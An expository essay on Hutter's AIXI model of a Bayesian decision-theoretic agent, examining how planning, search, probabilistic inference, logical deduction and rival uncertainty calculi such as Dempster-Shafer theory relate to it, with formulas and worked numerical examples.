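# How classical AI techniques relate to Bayesian decision-theoretic agent models

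## The universal agent and the claim that it contains classical AI

Classical AI covers the methods that AI researchers developed before deep learning: probabilistic and logical inference, utility maximisation, planning, heuristic search and knowledge engineering (hand-coding expert knowledge into a program). Each has its own formalism and standard problems. A Bayesian decision-theoretic agent, by contrast, is a single mathematical object that assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its surroundings, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) defined a very general agent of this kind, now known as AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and simpler ones start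 with more weight.

Hutter claimed that every AI problem can be formulated in the model and hence solved, and that the model lacks no important known AI methodology, with only computational aspects missing. "Solved" here means formally solved, and a footnote defines a formal solution as a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the answer. Later versions of the claim are slightly weaker. It covers most if not all AI problems in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) and "virtually all" in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024). Whether the claim holds depends on what it means for a model to contain a technique, which requires looking at the model itself.

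### The agent and its environment

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$. The environment answers with an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Rewards can be scarce: a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move. Then cycle $k+1$ begins. (Hutter's early papers write $y$ for the action and $x$ for observation and reward together. The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ come from the later ones.)

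The history $h_{<k}$ is the record $a_1o_1r_1\ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}r_{k-1}$ of all actions, observations and rewards before cycle $k$. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. An environment is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. Because this distribution can depend on the whole history, an action in the first cycle may affect the observation or reward in the thousandth.

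The value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum of future rewards, and the horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards the agent counts. If $m$ is the last cycle that counts, the horizon in cycle $k$ is $m-k+1$. A short horizon can make an otherwise sound agent act badly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a revised version of the 2000 paper, gives the example of a chess player with a horizon of 1, which would play very badly even if the rewards reflected the number of pieces on the board. Some later work replaces the cut-off with a discount. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) multiply a reward $t$ cycles ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the sum of rewards stays finite over infinitely many cycles.

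### A known environment: AIμ

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment, μ. AIμ is the agent that achieves the highest value in it. One finds its actions by working backwards from the horizon. After cycle $m$ there is nothing left to gain, so the value is 0. Before that, the best obtainable value after a history is

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<k}) = \max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\mu(o_kr_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\,\bigl[r_k + V^*_\mu(h_{<k}a_ko_kr_k)\bigr]$$

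For each action, the sum averages the immediate reward plus the best value obtainable afterwards over the environment's possible responses. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average. Expanding the recursion to the horizon gives alternating maxima and averages, a structure computer scientists call expectimax.

The order of operations in expectimax matters. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then earns 1 for naming it correctly. It will always earn 1, whereas an agent that had to choose before the toss could expect only 0.5. Expectimax gives the correct value of 1 because it takes the maximum over answers inside the average over observations, so the choice can depend on what the agent has seen.

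Hutter does not claim that any of this is new. He describes it as the essence of sequential decision theory, the theory of optimal choice over time that goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. AIμ's only unusual feature is that it uses whole histories as states. It therefore needs no Markov assumption (the assumption that the current state and action alone determine what happens next), but every state occurs at most once in the agent's life. If μ is computable and the horizon and the sets of actions, observations and rewards are all finite, a program can find the best action by checking every case.

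### An unknown environment: AIXI

Outside of games and puzzles an agent rarely knows μ. The Bayesian remedy is to replace μ with a mixture ξ, a weighted average of all the environments ν that the agent considers possible:

$$\xi(o_1r_1\ldots o_kr_k \mid a_1\ldots a_k) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(o_1r_1\ldots o_kr_k \mid a_1\ldots a_k)$$

Here the bar means only that the agent's actions are inputs; the environment's response in each cycle still does not depend on anything after that cycle's action. AIXI is the agent that results when the mixture covers all computable environments and the weights $w_\nu$ follow a universal prior, which gives each of them positive weight. In the standard form, the weight of ν is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a fixed universal computer. Each extra bit of complexity therefore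 halves an environment's weight. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter added actions to it. Hutter presents the prior as a compromise between Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Occam's preference for the simplest one.

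One can also sum directly over programs. Each program $q$ then stands for one deterministic environment and carries the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. In this form the whole agent fits on a line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

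The innermost sum runs over the programs $q$ that output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when the universal machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The first $k-1$ actions, observations and rewards are already in the past, so programs that contradict this history drop out of the sum. This elimination is AIXI's only learning algorithm. The weights of the remaining programs add up to the probability of one particular future, multiplied by a factor that Bayes' rule would divide out. That factor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

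The bracket to the left of the weights adds up the rewards in that future. The sum over $o_mr_m$ then averages over the environment's last response, and $\max_{a_m}$ picks the best last action given everything that came before it. The same averaging and maximizing repeat for each earlier step back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the action itself rather than its value.

Suppose, for example, that one cycle remains and two programs are consistent with the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second.

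| | First environment (weight 0.8) | Second environment (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Action B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |

The agent picks A. If the second environment is the true one, this is a mistake, and AIμ would have picked B. AIXI is optimal on average over the weighted environments but can do badly in some of them. The choice also depends on the difference in program length. If the second program were 4 bits long, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3 and the two actions would tie. If the programs were equally long, B would win by 0.75 to 0.5. Lengths depend in turn on the universal machine, and some priors do serious harm. Under the "dogmatic prior" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, the agent is nearly sure that any departure from one fixed policy means zero reward forever.

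When more than one cycle remains, the same formula also determines when to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, points out that AIXI needs no bonus for curiosity. An action likely to reveal something useful raises the expected reward of later cycles, and expectimax counts that gain like any other. Once the agent is sure enough of its environment, it stops exploring.

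The predictions of ξ converge to those of μ if μ is computable, which is the basis for claiming that the agent learns. No program can compute ξ exactly.

### Hutter's inventory

In section 9 of the 2000 paper, Hutter goes through the known methods of AI and looks for each one in the structure of the model. The 2003 version repeats the list with small changes.

| Method | Its place in the model, according to Hutter |
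|---|---|
| Probability theory and utility theory | The heart of the model: ξ is the agent's belief, total expected reward its utility |
| Reinforcement learning | Built in through the rewards |
| Planning | Expectimax with a horizon above 1, read as abstract planning |
| Informed and heuristic search | Expectimax again: informed search under μ, heuristic search under ξ, with ξ as a heuristic for μ |
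| Minimax game playing | What AIμ does when its opponent plays minimax |
| Problem solving | Only in the form of maximising expected future reward |
| Knowledge engineering and representation | The question of how to train the agent |
| Supervised learning | Emergent |
| Language and image processing | Skills that the agent must learn from scratch |
| Fuzzy logic, possibility theory, Dempster–Shafer theory (alternative calculi of uncertainty) | Partly outdated, partly reducible to Bayesian probability |
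| Boolean logic about the external world | Emergent at best |
| Genetic algorithms, neural networks | Possibly useful for making the model practical |

The entries vary in strength. Anyone can check the first two against the equation. The entry for planning is an interpretation of the equation, and Hutter words it as one. The entry for heuristic search uses "heuristic" loosely. In the search literature, a heuristic function is a quick estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal, and it compensates for limited computing time. ξ compensates for limited knowledge of the environment, and it is far from quick to compute. The entry for knowledge engineering turns a technique into a task for whoever trains the agent. Hutter says only that AIXI stores what it has learned "in some form not specified further".

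Some methods on the list appear nowhere in the equation. Hutter argued that the agent has to find short codes for the behaviour of its environment, and that if someone could inspect those codes for a realistic environment, they might find the missing methods in them, and perhaps new ones. He called this "pure speculation at this point". A few lines later he concluded that the model lacks no known AI methodology, but for the methods missing from the equation, that conclusion rests on the speculation.

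### Five relations between a technique and the model

The word "contain" covers several different relations, and the inventory mixes them.

A technique is built into an agent if removing it from the definition would leave a different agent. The Bayesian mixture, the maximisation of expected reward and the alternation of maximum and average are all built into AIXI in this sense, but that does not make them necessary for universal intelligence. Kim and Lee constructed an agent, AIQI, that can approach optimal behaviour without explicit planning. It has no model of its environment and never simulates a future. Given the history and a candidate action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to predict the total reward over a fixed number of coming cycles. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that,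 for any ε above 0, one can choose the agent's parameters so that its value eventually falls short of the optimum by at most ε, with probability 1. The proof assumes that the mixture includes the correct predictor for the agent's own behaviour. The guarantee concerns the long run, whereas AIXI maximises expected reward under its prior from the first cycle.

Other techniques are special cases of the general formula, obtained by restricting the environment, the rewards or the horizon. Hutter notes that AIμ reduces in this way to a range of known models. The reduction can fail when μ, the known environment, is replaced by ξ, the mixture used when the agent has to learn its environment. On a sequence-prediction task, AIμ is ordinary Bayesian prediction, but Hutter found that AIXI does not reduce to the expected counterpart, Solomonoff's universal predictor. This is partly because ξ assigns probabilities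 only to the environment's answers and none to the agent's actions. The two match if the mixture contains only passive environments, whose course the agent cannot influence.

The agent may also learn a technique. The case that Hutter worked out most fully is supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. Suppose the environment shows the agent pairs of an object and its property, mixed with questions in which the property is missing, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Any short program that predicts this stream has to encode the relation $R$ between objects and properties, so the examples alone favour programs that contain $R$. The agent must then learn only to look up the object in question and output its property. That takes a small program of fixed size, which a few rewards are enough to identify. If the agent saw questions without examples, the rewards would have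 to convey all $K(R)$ bits of the relation, which would take far longer. Hutter offers this argument as motivation and not as a theorem, and he expects near-optimal behaviour under further conditions on the environment.

Computation does not reduce AIXI's reward, so AIXI has no reason to prune a search tree or store an intermediate result. Such techniques might still follow from its principles if each step of computation did reduce the reward, because a method that saves steps may then be the best policy. Hutter's list does not include this relation because it leaves out computation.

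Finally, a designer can import a technique for reasons that come from outside the model. The 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues approximates AIXI with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many simple predictors, and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by sampling possible futures. Both are established algorithms, and neither appears in AIXI's equation. Logic is emergent at best in AIXI, but for AIXItl, Hutter's own computable variant, the designer has to add by hand an implementation of first-order logic, a universal Turing machine defined within it, and a proof system.

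The line between learning a technique and importing it is not sharp. A designer could encode a special-purpose algorithm in the agent's first observation and let the agent learn it from there. Hutter concedes that it would be cheating to say that such an agent contained no special-purpose algorithms. A technique can also relate to the model in more than one way. Minimax is a special case of AIμ, and AIXI can come to play minimax by learning that its opponent does.

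### Expressing a problem and deriving a method

The claim that every AI problem can be formulated in the model means that, for each problem, one can write down an environment and a reward such that the agent with the highest value solves it. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is easy to express this way. The action is a tour, and the reward is the negative of its length. AIμ knows all the distances and outputs the shortest tour in its first cycle.

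This formulation doesn't provide a practical way to find short tours. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours of 20 cities, and the definition of AIμ amounts to a search through all of them. Hutter remarks that the model contributes nothing to the problem without an efficient approximation, and calls reducing simple problems to AIXI "overkill". Similarly, AIXI would need few examples to learn to decrypt RSA, a standard public-key cipher, because a decryption program can be very short. It needs only to factor the public key and then apply a simple formula, but it could take an astronomically long time to run. Hutter regards this separation of data efficiency from computing time as one of the main insights behind the theory.

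The framework can also express any computable policy, however foolish, as the optimal solution to some problem. The environment only needs to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. Showing that a technique is optimal for some problem in the framework is therefore little evidence in its favour.

Deriving a technique also requires showing, from the model's premises and any other stated assumptions, why it is preferable to its rivals. Looking ahead can be derived this way, because the goal of maximising total reward over several cycles gives a reason to prefer it to taking the best immediate reward. Hutter shows that a greedy agent fails to find the minimum of an unknown function. The tour-finding algorithms that people use cannot be derived from AIμ alone, because a theory that ignores running time gives no reason to prefer a fast algorithm to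 a slow one with the same output.

Much of heuristic search exists to save time on problems that are already well defined, and a model that ignores computation time has the least to offer there. It has more to offer where the problem itself is hard to define. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. AIXI gives a precise statement of them, which is a contribution even without an algorithm.

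Hutter did hope that specialised models could be derived from AIXI, and the 2003 version suggests that it might serve as a "supermodel" for this purpose. In 2009 he compared its role to that of minimax in game theory, which is infeasible for most interesting games but is the ideal that most game-playing algorithms approximate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* calls the model "far from being a blueprint for a solution". Genewein and colleagues write that the derivation of practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive", much as thermodynamics does not immediately yield a recipe for building a modern combustion engine.

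## Probabilistic inference and logical deduction

Classical AI had two main methods of inference. Probabilistic inference assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as evidence comes in. Logical deduction derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. AIXI's definition includes Bayesian inference but not logic. The absence of logic seems odd at first, because deduction looks like the special case of probabilistic inference in which every probability is 0 or 1.

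### Why AI turned to probability

In the early 1980s few AI researchers used probability theory to handle uncertainty. Parsons, a computer scientist, recalls that the mainstream opinion in 1985 was that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. Designers of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, attached certainty factors and similar numbers to the rules and combined them with their own formulas. In *Strong & Weak Methods*, Fox (1985) reported some success with fuzzy logic, Bayesian methods and Dempster–Shafer theory.

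Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) replied that the rival schemes were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". Cheeseman attributed much of the resistance to the habit of interpreting a probability as a frequency. A frequency requires a series of similar cases, so it is of little use in judging whether one particular patient has a tumour, whereas a degree of belief can apply to a single case. The complaint about computation and data was a separate problem, since a full probability table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) addressed it with Bayesian networks, graphs of direct dependence between variables that often reduce the table to a manageable size.

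All this made probability usable. Two older arguments aim to show that anyone with degrees of belief is obliged to use it.

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, uses bets to justify the probability axioms. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also to degree 0.6 that it will not. This person regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that anyone whose degrees of belief violate the axioms is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference*, a paper from the AI debate over uncertainty, directs the argument at researchers who wanted to replace probability. It adds that the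 betting is dispensable, since the axioms can also be derived from the requirement that no alternative choice of numbers does better whatever happens.

Richard Cox's theorem of 1946 does without bets and losses. Let $\mathrm{Bel}(V\mid U)$ be a real number for the degree of belief in $V$ given $U$. Cox asked for two things. The belief in not-$V$ should depend only on the belief in $V$, and the belief in "$V$ and $V'$" should depend only on the belief in $V$ and the belief in $V'$ once $V$ is given:

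$$\mathrm{Bel}(\neg V\mid U)=S\bigl(\mathrm{Bel}(V\mid U)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Bel}(V\wedge V'\mid U)=F\bigl(\mathrm{Bel}(V'\mid V\wedge U),\ \mathrm{Bel}(V\mid U)\bigr)$$

Probabilities satisfy both equations with $S(x)=1-x$ and $F(x,y)=xy$. Cox concluded that every other solution is probability on a different scale, such as odds. Hutter cites this theorem as the reason an agent's degrees of belief should obey the same axioms as physical chances.

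The two equations alone do not guarantee that a belief function can be rescaled into a probability. Halpern (1999), in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed a counterexample on a finite set of possibilities. In it, $S(x)$ is $1-x$ and $F$ is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing, so the failure does not come from irregular functions. The proof fails at a step that needs $F$ to be associative, meaning that $F(x,F(y,z))=F(F(x,y),z)$. Cox's second equation guarantees this only for triples of values that occur as beliefs about nested events. A finite domain has only finitely many such triples, and $F$ need not be associative for other values.

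Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values and so escapes the counterexample. Halpern (1999), in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded that Cox had made this assumption but argued that it makes the theorem less persuasive. A smooth associative $F$ is multiplication on another scale, so the assumption contains much of the conclusion. A finite domain also needs another, less natural equation for $S$. One way around this is to add irrelevant events to the domain, such as tosses of a fair coin, until the values that occur lie close together everywhere. Another is to require that the same $F$ and $S$ work for all domains. *The Inference Framework* (2022) objects that a finite set of propositions can take its degrees of belief from a continuous scale. That is true, but it doesn't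 explain why $F$ must behave well at values that no proposition takes.

Other proofs start from different assumptions. *The Cox Theorem* drops the continuity assumption by extending plausibility from propositions to unknown quantities, and *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) assumes only that certain properties of classical propositional logic still hold when it is extended to uncertain reasoning.

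The finite-domain problem is minor for AIXI because the agent considers infinitely many environments, including some that toss fair coins. A more serious problem is the assumption that a degree of belief is always a single number, which implies that any two beliefs are comparable. Davis, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, also objects that theorems of this kind prove that some probabilistic model exists for a reasoning task but leave open whether a useful one does. AIXI illustrates this objection because its model exists but no computer can evaluate it.

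### Bayes' rule inside the mixture

An example shows how the mixture learns. An agent can pull a left or a right lever, and each pull wins or loses. The agent considers three environments. In environment A, each lever wins half the time. In B, the left lever always wins and the right one never does. In C, both always win. The agent pulls the left lever three times and wins each time.

| | Prior | After 1 win | After 2 wins | After 3 wins |
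|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A (both levers random) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Weight of B (only left wins) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| Weight of C (both win) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| ξ's probability of a win on the left | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| ξ's probability of a win on the right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column is calculated by multiplying each environment's prior weight by the probability of three wins in that environment. This gives 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The total is 9/16, and dividing by it gives 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The prediction for the next pull is the average of the three environments' predictions, weighted by these values.

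If B is the true environment, the predictions for the left lever approach the truth quickly. A general theorem limits how much error can accumulate on the way. Write $x_k$ for the observation and reward in cycle $k$, and $w$ for the prior weight of the true environment μ. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, state it for any number of cycles $n$ and any sequence of actions. When μ is one of the environments in the mixture, it reads

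$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{x_k}\bigl(\mu(x_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)-\xi(x_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The proof uses the fact that $w\mu$ is one of the terms that add up to the mixture $\xi$, so $\xi$ gives every sequence of responses at least $w$ times its true probability. Therefore $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. The expected value of $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is a sum of one term per cycle, and each term is at least as large as the squared error in that cycle.

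In the lever example, $w$ is 1/4, so the bound is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The actual total squared error is about 0.21. For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, $w$ is $2^{-100}$ and the bound is $100\ln 2$, or about 69. The squared error can then exceed 0.01 in at most about 6,900 cycles on average, however long the agent runs. Each additional bit of complexity adds about 0.69 to the bound. If μ lies outside the class of environments, the bound has an extra term for the divergence between μ and the best available substitute, and this term can keep growing with more cycles.

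The theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes. In the last row of the table, environments B and C agree about the left lever and disagree about the right one, so pulling the left lever can never distinguish them. The prediction for the right lever stays at 0.5 while the true value is 0 or 1, and the bound still holds. An agent that has to choose between levers needs both predictions. Hutter acknowledges that AIXI's actions converge to those of AIμ only if its predictions also converge for the actions it rejects, and that in some relevant environments they do not. Expectimax planning, not the convergence theorem, gives the agent a reason to try the right lever if the information is worth the reward it may give up.

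Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows how much the guarantee weakens when a learned predictor only approximates the mixture. Let η be the predictor's expected excess loss, in bits, over a training run, and let κ measure how much more often some situation arises for the deployed agent than in the training data. The total squared error in an environment of weight $w$ can then grow in proportion to $\kappa\eta/w$. For a 20-bit environment, with κ equal to 1 and η equal to 0.001 bits, the upper bound is about 1,500, compared with 14 for the exact mixture. Suwandi also proves that errors of this order do occur in infinitely many environments, so a predictor with very small average excess loss can still fail badly in environments that were rare in training.

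### Are the rival calculi reducible to probability?

In his inventory, Hutter dismisses fuzzy logic, possibility theory and Dempster–Shafer theory in one sentence as partly outdated and partly reducible to Bayesian probability. He gives no argument of his own but refers to Cheeseman, who had claimed in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985) that fuzzy approaches use exactly the same representation as probability and that, where the rules of calculation differ, probability assumes less.

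In fuzzy logic, a truth value of 0.5 for "Anna is tall" expresses the vagueness of the word "tall", not doubt about Anna's height, which may be known to the millimetre. *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, another paper from the 1980s debate, makes this distinction and assigns belief to Bayesian theory, vagueness to fuzzy sets and evidential support to Dempster–Shafer theory. Fuzzy logic therefore calculates differently from probability theory. It usually takes the smaller of two values for a conjunction, so "Anna is tall and Anna is not tall" gets 0.5, whereas probability theory gives it 0.

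AIXI can nevertheless do without fuzzy truth values. It needs to predict observations and rewards, and it can assign an ordinary probability to the event that a randomly chosen speaker would call Anna tall. This replaces the question about vagueness with one about speakers, which is enough for an agent that only has to act. Hutter does not address in his remark whether this is also a theory of vagueness.

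Dempster–Shafer theory is harder to reduce. It allows an agent to assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Suppose a witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 says that it rained, and that an unreliable witness's report gives no evidence either way. The agent assigns 0.8 to "rain" and the remaining 0.2 to the set "rain or no rain". The belief in an event is the sum of everything assigned to that event or to a subset of it, so the belief in rain is 0.8 and the belief in no rain is 0. These do not add up to 1, which is why *Resource theories of knowledge* (2015) describes belief functions as obeying axioms similar to those of probability but weaker. If a second, independent and equally reliable witness agrees, the belief in rain rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

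A Bayesian must also assign a probability $p$ that it rained given that the witness is unreliable. The probability of rain is then 0.8 + 0.2$p$, which ranges from 0.8 to 1 depending on $p$. The belief function therefore translates into a set of probability distributions, whereas AIXI has only one. An agent with a set of distributions also needs a new decision rule, because an action may have the highest expected reward under some of them but not others.

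### The probability that ξ leaves unassigned

AIXI's own mixture turns out to have a gap of the same kind. Some programs print a few observations and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can sort out all such programs beforehand, so they remain in the mixture. If programs with a tenth of the current weight never answer the next action, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to only 0.9. Mathematicians call a distribution that may sum to less than 1 a semimeasure. Hutter named the missing amount the evidence gap,

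$$g=1-\sum_{x_k}\xi(x_k\mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

and suggested in 2000 that its interpretation might resemble that of the unassigned belief in Dempster–Shafer theory.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the gap as a chance of death, after which the agent receives no more reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument for this interpretation and find it equally natural to treat the gap as total ignorance about what comes next. Formally, they attach the missing probability to the finite history at which the predictions stop. An event's probability then includes the missing probability from every history whose continuations all belong to the event. This is how one computes a Dempster–Shafer belief, with "any continuation of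 this history" as the undivided set. Hutter's guess was therefore a good one, though it fits poorly with his view that Dempster–Shafer theory is outdated or reducible.

Ignorance in this sense corresponds to the set of all distributions that divide the missing probability among the possible continuations. To choose actions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to belief functions and similar measures. Here it equals the lowest expected utility over the set, so the agent assumes the worst about whatever it does not know.

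In one of their examples, the better policy depends on how the agent interprets a stop in the environment's responses. In each cycle the agent can take a safe action with reward 1 or a risky one with reward 2, but the risky action stops the responses with probability 1/2. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If the agent treats a stop as death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3 and always choosing the safe one has a value of 1. If it treats a stop as ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle, the smallest reward in this environment, so the risky policy has a value of 4/3 and becomes the better one.

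In the standard setting, where rewards are non-negative and include 0, the two interpretations agree. The worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is the same as death, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the usual value. With negative rewards, the interpretations differ again. An agent that expects only punishment has a reason to seek death, which ends the punishment, but no reason to seek a future about which it assumes the worst. The Choquet version also has the technical advantage that, under mild conditions, an algorithm can approximate its values from below, which is often impossible under the death interpretation when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance by itself doesn't justify pessimism. One could also rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed for prediction.

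### Deduction as the limit of certainty

Cox wanted rules of inference that agree with classical logic wherever the premises have definite truth values, as *Generalized probabilities in statistical theories* (2014) recounts. The rules of probability do. Take the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". For any probabilities at all,

$$P(B)\ \ge\ P(A)+P(\text{if }A\text{ then }B)-1$$

If both premises of a valid argument have probability 1, so does the conclusion. If both have probability 0.9, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8. The premises' uncertainties add up, so when an argument has a hundred premises with a probability of 0.99 each, the probability of its conclusion could be as low as 0. Probability also lets an agent withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. A bird probably flies and a penguin almost certainly does not, so an agent can withdraw the conclusion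 "Tweety flies" on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic does not allow this, and Cheeseman recommended probability over the "default logics" that AI researchers had devised for the purpose.

Probabilistic inference agrees with deduction only in classical logic. *The Inference Framework* reports the philosopher Mark Colyvan's objection that Cox's result relies on the law of excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), and that some logics omit this law.

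A more damaging problem for AI is that the probability axioms presuppose the results of deduction. If A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A, even if the agent hasn't noticed the implication. An agent that obeys the axioms must therefore be certain of every logical truth from the start, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

Nobody has computed the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰, and most people would give a probability of 1/10 to its being a 7. This answer violates the probability axioms. The digit follows from the definition of π and the rules of arithmetic, and the agent is certain of both, so the probability of a 7 must be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 1/10 is therefore irrational by the standard of the Dutch book argument, even though it is the most sensible answer available to someone working by hand. Bayes' rule also cannot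 describe what happens when a computer works out the digit. The computation only derives a consequence of statements that already had probability 1, and conditioning on something of probability 1 changes nothing, so it cannot improve the estimate.

AIXI is omniscient in this way. The mixture ξ adds up the weights of all programs that print a given output, no matter how long they run before printing it. Hutter points out that if the environment shows the digits of π in order, ξ will predict the next digit with high probability after the first few. Predicting the digit at place 10¹⁰⁰ would be no harder than predicting the one at place 100. AIXI would have no use for a pocket calculator in its environment once it had identified the program that the calculator implements.

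### Does deduction emerge from induction and planning?

Hutter counts deduction among the many faces of intelligence and, in 2009, described everything beyond the model's few ingredients as emergent. On this view an agent needs no separate faculty for logic, because it gets deduction for free from induction and planning. Chess gives the clearest illustration. An agent can learn the rules by induction from watching games. Expectimax then examines the moves and replies that the rules allow and may discover that a queen sacrifice forces mate in four. The mate follows from the rules with certainty, so the agent has in effect proved a small theorem. The same agent could learn to write proofs if the environment rewarded valid ones. (Some researchers go the other way and treat planning itself as a form of probabilistic inference.)

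This is a convincing description of AIXI's behaviour but a circular account of how deduction works. AIXI will act on the logical consequences of what it has learned, and an observer might well call it a good logician. But expectimax can draw the consequences of a learned rule because ξ already contains the output of every program that embodies the rule, and real agents need deduction to work out those outputs. A machine with limited time has to decide which consequences to derive and in what order, and the model does not explain how to decide either. AIXItl relies on a proof system that its designer adds.

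### Probabilities for logical sentences

If logic does not emerge from the model, one can try to add it by assigning probabilities directly to logical sentences, as Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther did in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2013). They start from a set of sentences with given probabilities and ask what probabilities all other sentences should have. These probabilities should agree with deduction when the given ones are 0 or 1, and should also let evidence confirm general laws.

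Laws such as "all ravens are black" are the difficult part. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther adopt a condition due to the logician Haim Gaifman, under which the probability of a law is the limit of the probabilities of its first $n$ instances taken together:

$$P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\bigl(\varphi(1)\wedge\cdots\wedge\varphi(n)\bigr)$$

After the agent observes $n$ black ravens, Bayes' rule sets the law's probability to $P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))$ divided by the probability of the $n$ instances. As $n$ grows, the divisor approaches the numerator and the ratio approaches 1. The agent therefore becomes convinced of a true law if the law's prior probability is above 0. The 2013 paper proves that some priors satisfy Gaifman's condition and give a positive probability to every sentence that passes a suitable consistency test.

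If an agent is certain of the sums and products of all particular numbers, Gaifman's condition requires it to give probability 1 to every law of arithmetic whose instances are all true, and probability 0 to every law with a false instance. Repeating this step for more complicated sentences fixes the probability of every sentence of arithmetic at 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truths, so no program can compute these probabilities, or even approach them by successive corrections. The construction specifies ideal beliefs about logic, but it does not help someone working by hand assign a probability to a digit of π they have not calculated.

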